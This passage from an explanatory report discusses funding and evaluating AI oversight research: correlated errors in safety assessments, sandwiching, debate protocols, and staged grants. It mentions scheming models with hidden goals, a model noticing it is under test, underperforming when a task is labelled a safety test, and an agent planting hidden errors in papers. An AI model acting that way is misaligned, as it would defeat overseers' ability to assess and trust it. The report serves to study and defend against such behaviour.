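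Bowkis and three colleagues, including Pfau and Irving, are more worried. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without trying to sabotage anything. Such an assessment would estimate the chance that the next model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so people have to infer it from many indirect results, and experts may be systematically bad at that.

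Mistakes in different studies can have the same cause. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, which would make a scheming model look as reassuring as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though every paper reported its own result correctly.

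Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Most sciences correct their mistakes through later work, but a mistake in a safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone corrects the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight protocols solve this. Even when the assessment is broken into smaller questions, someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and the protocols have no good way of combining uncertain answers that depend on one another. They suggest testing new protocols on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, which amounts to sandwiching. Researchers could also give non-experts, helped by agents, a research project that was finished after the model's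 knowledge cutoff and see which team structures reproduce the correct results. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team uses AI to look for them. These tests look like good value because their results could change how much research a company hands over to agents.

Resolution is investing heavily in automation anyway, though its founders admit they aren't confident it will work in time. They hope that checking theory against experiments will give them two ways to screen out false progress.

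### Current funding and its conditions

When Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether to prioritise such work and wasn't seeking applications for it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since given Resolution a $160 million grant, confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, not on research results. Resolution can pass on a small part of the base to outside projects, and says it will look for "high-quality" alignment research and shared infrastructure that it depends on.

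The UK institute's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project. In 2025, Pfau invited proposals for theory, data sets, evaluations and new methods that addressed gaps in a safety case. The team wanted many attempts at each gap. Applicants can name the claim their work would support, which gives them a clearer test to meet than general promise.

At the figures used earlier, comparing two protocols in a human study costs $12,250 in participants' wages, less than a ten-thousandth of Resolution's grant. Researchers' time and the wait for results are probably bigger obstacles to such studies than wages.

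Funders can also release money in stages. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train a model that answers questions about other models. For example, a program could give a model the same tasks with and without a label identifying them as a safety test, then check whether it performs worse with the label. The oversight model would learn to predict the results of many such programs. Running a program always gives a correct training example, though the program may not capture the question someone meant to ask. Transluce plans to scale up in stages that each show whether the project is on track, so a funder could decide whether to continue before paying for the next stage.

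### When to invest more, redesign or stop

Disappointing results can mean very different things, depending on what else the researchers measured.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| People using the method beat the model alone, on new questions and with another model | The method helps people find mistakes | Invest more, and test it during training |
| Model judges improve but people don't | The judge model is a poor substitute for people | Redesign the method using tests with people |
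| Nobody improves, and unaided overseers were already about as accurate as the model | There was hardly any gap to close | Redesign the test |
| The difference could easily be chance | Too few independent judgements | Run a larger study, if the answer would still change the decision |
| The method keeps failing with better models, prompts and judges, for a reason researchers understand | The protocol has a basic flaw | Stop refining it and work on the flaw |

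A failed experiment is much stronger evidence against the protocol it tested than against the whole approach. A funder who gave up on debate after the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 would have missed the gains that Michael, Khan and their colleagues later found. Those gains were over a baseline that was easier to beat, though, with judges who couldn't see the story.

To put rough numbers on this, suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound. Suppose also that, because early protocols are often poor, one based on a sound approach succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 5% for an unsound approach. A failure lowers the funder's estimate of that chance from 50% to 46%, whereas a success raises it to 80%. Five independent failures would lower it to 30%. But if all five used the same weak judge, they would lower it little more than a single failure would.

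The obfuscated arguments in Barnes's physics debates were a better reason to stop, since Barnes found no rule that prevented them. More debates under the same rules would probably have added little, but a new protocol designed to prevent such arguments is worth testing. Pfau describes one, from work led by Jonah Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind, that changes which debater has to break a claim into parts. It should avoid obfuscated arguments if certain assumptions about the stability of arguments hold, and experiments could check whether real arguments satisfy those assumptions.
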